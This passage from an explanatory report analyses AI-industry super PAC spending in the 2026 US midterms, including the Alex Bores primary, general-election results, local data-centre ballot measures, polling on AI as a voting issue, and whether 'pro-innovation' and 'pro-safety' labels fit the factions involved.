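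Some donors also gave to partisan groups outside these networks. A donor can fund both parties' candidates through an AI network and still be one of the president's largest backers. Greg Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC allied with Donald Trump (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

### Alex Bores in New York

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly who was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, so defeating him would have warned other state legislators against similar bills. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for both Leading the Future and Fairshake, described Bores as a tool of the effective altruism movement. Bores replied that the network seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

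The candidate was not close to leading the race at the time. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped him by making him, then little known, the chosen target of a $100 million industry campaign.

By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in his House primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg put spending in his favour at $19 million by including other groups that wanted AI safeguards. Sledge's analysis of election filings puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly below Stan's total. That is 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

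Bores lost on 23 June to another Democratic Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The candidate Leading the Future attacked lost, but the new congressman, Lasher, has much the same policy. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost. It is hard to say whether either network's money changed the result, because observers already expected Lasher to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. The attack could still have deterred state legislators from sponsoring AI bills, but decisions not to sponsor a bill leave little evidence.

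Bores told The Intercept that the money had made AI a more prominent issue. Both networks became more cautious afterwards. By late October, only 5% of the direct spending in Sledge's analysis had gone to contested general-election races.

### What happened in November

| Group | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed Republicans in three competitive races | All three lost |
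| Public First, Democrats | Backed Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener | All four won |
| Public First, Republicans | Backed Pete Ricketts, Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer | Only Ricketts won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

(The results are from Gage's guide, which names the networks' most notable candidates but not every one they supported.)

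Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure supported Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She had taken the seat in July after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham, who had supported an AI licensing agency in 2023. She said in a debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. Andrews won the election. The network had spent $4.8 million on Graham according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to the filings Transformer had counted by 6 November.

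The network's other two losses were in House races in Montana and North Carolina. All of its winning candidates except Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, ran in safe seats. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Moskowitz's race does not fit a division between pro-innovation Republicans and pro-safety Democrats. Leading the Future, on the innovation side, backed Moskowitz, a Democrat, while Public First, on the safety side, backed Singer, the Republican he defeated.

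In Michigan's Senate race, Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans, spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers, who also lost. The choice was odd because Rogers had called in September for slower AI development. The group may have chosen him before he said so, or it may have cared more about a Republican Senate than about his view of AI.

### Money and the Democratic wave

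Democrats won both chambers of Congress, flipping more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where the party had not won a Senate election since 1932. They also won a majority of governorships for the first time in 20 years, according to *Final Thoughts on Progressives' Biggest Night in a Generation* (vanden Heuvel, 2026). Voters were unhappy about prices, a war and Trump himself, so many Republicans would have lost even if AI companies had spent nothing.

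The swing towards Democrats makes the populist groups' perfect record less impressive. The 11 defeats they claim involve ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine were Republicans. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the swing are hard to separate. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. The swing cannot explain his defeat, but one race is not enough to show that the group's spending caused it.

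Public First's results are more useful because one network, with one set of aims, supported candidates of both parties. All four of its Democrats won, but only one of its five Republicans did. That Republican, Senator Ricketts of Nebraska, had far more help from the cryptocurrency group Fairshake. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent, while Public First spent $263,000 in his primary. If an endorsement from the safety side had much influence on voters, more of Public First's Republicans should have won. But the network did not choose its candidates at random, and its Republicans may have faced harder races.

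Primaries offer a better comparison because all the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing cannot favour one over another. By summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won.

Both AI networks could win more than 90% of their primaries because they rarely supported rivals in the same race and often chose favourites. For example, Leading the Future spent $500,000 supporting Jessica Steinmann, a Trump-endorsed candidate in Texas (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy and shows how it inflated Fairshake's record. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its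 candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. The two AI networks spent heavily on opposite sides in only one primary, in New York's 12th district, and a third candidate won.

Victories in safe seats show even less about the effect of money, but the margins could be informative. A researcher could compare Republicans whom Leading the Future supported with Republicans in similar districts who got no AI money. If both groups' margins fell eight points from 2024, the network's money would appear to have won no votes. If the supported candidates' margins fell only six points, the money might have added about two, provided the network had not picked stronger candidates.

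When Leading the Future promised money for Aaron Flint's primary campaign in Montana's 1st district, Fox News described the district as reliably Republican. Flint won the primary but lost the general election in November 2026.

### Votes on data centres

Ballot measures remove the candidates altogether. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures related to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Most proposed bans, temporary halts or stricter planning rules. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of them, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota. (One early report, in the libertarian magazine Reason, said all but two.)

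Of the 41 measures, almost 20 were in Ohio and several others were in conservative places, so a Democratic wave cannot easily explain the one-sided result. But communities usually vote on data centres because many residents already dislike them, so the measures are not a representative sample of the country. One measure, in Kansas, was about battery storage rather than data centres.

National surveys also found opposition to data centres in both parties. University of Massachusetts researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August and reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as noise.

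Politicians in both parties responded to opposition to AI data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. Many Republicans also backed away from the industry, and Husted sponsored a bill to stop data centres from raising household electricity costs. Trump continued to defend data centres, saying that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one.

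### Did AI decide votes?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that only 3% of voters in an October NBC poll called AI data centres the country's most important issue. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 1% of voters named AI as their top issue, compared with 29% who named the cost of living.

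These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. The exit poll asked how much AI mattered, and a voter could give the same answer about prices, health care and Trump. The other polls made people choose one issue. The exit poll is therefore evidence that most voters were thinking about AI, but not that 56% would have voted differently without it.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most voters who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, and concluded that the opposition had helped the party. This pattern would appear even if the issue had changed no votes. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans all voted for their own party, and 76 of the Democrats and 52 of the Republicans opposed data centres, as in the Massachusetts survey, 59% of the opponents would vote Democratic. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed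 a data centre in their area but still mostly voted Republican.

Another exit poll, commissioned by the advocacy group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage over Republicans on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Even if the figure is right, voters can prefer a party's position on an issue without basing their vote on it.

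Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The magazine *Reason* noted that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats less to gain. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult districts were more likely to try the message.

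AI probably hurt Republicans somewhat, mainly by adding to anger about prices. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* found that many people blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and that candidates combined the two complaints into one message about the cost of living. Nobody has shown that AI decided control of either chamber, and Democrats won too many seats for that to be likely.

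### Do "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" still fit?

Transformer's tracker sorts super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage argues that these labels hide important differences and instead divides AI politics into six factions.

| Faction | Main concern or approach | Part in the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Growth, competition with China and one federal law | Leading the Future |
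| AI Safety | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Public First |
| AI Populists | Who controls AI | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
| MAGA Populists | Big Tech's power, from the right | Voters opposed to data centres, and Republican candidates whom both networks courted |
| AI Ethics | Harm that AI already does | No campaign spending |
| Pragmatists | Workable legislation | Influence on the text of bills |

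There is a strong case for dropping the labels "safety" and "innovation" when describing voters. A voter who opposes a data centre because of its water use may have no view on whether AI could escape human control. A safety advocate need not oppose data centres, which Anthropic needs as much as OpenAI does. So although the local votes went badly for Leading the Future's side, they were not an endorsement of Public First's programme.

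Candidates, too, talked more about ordinary harms than about catastrophe. Lasher spoke in his victory speech of protecting children, jobs and the environment. Weigel found that Democrats campaigning in 2025 compared chatbots that gave children dangerous advice to the tobacco industry. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm adopted some of this language in advertisements that called for AI standards to protect children and jobs while letting American companies win. The label "pro-safety" therefore does little to distinguish the two sides, since both promise to protect children.

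The labels still describe the dispute between the two largest networks reasonably well. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans paid for a campaign to replace state laws with one light federal law, and Anthropic helped pay for a campaign for stricter rules on frontier models. That disagreement remained after the election and concerns bills that Congress may consider. But the label "pro-safety" also covers the populist groups, which raised money from different people and had little interest in helping Republicans. Counting all $44.4 million as money for AI safety therefore overstates how much came from people worried about catastrophe.

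Gage's scheme has weaknesses. Three of her six factions spent nothing on candidates, so the election results cannot measure their support. The distinction between AI populists and MAGA populists is partly one of party, since both groups distrust large technology companies and opposed data centres. A candidate can also belong to more than one faction. Rutinel, the Colorado Democrat, had support from Public First and from a super PAC that a cryptocurrency billionaire funded to campaign for AI regulation.

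Franzen observed that winning Democrats did not share a single AI policy either. Some Republicans did not want to leave the subject to them. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord under which AI companies promised safeguards, outside audits and board oversight, with no new regulator to enforce these promises. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that his party had lost ground on AI safety but could win the issue by 2028 if it wrote the accord into law.
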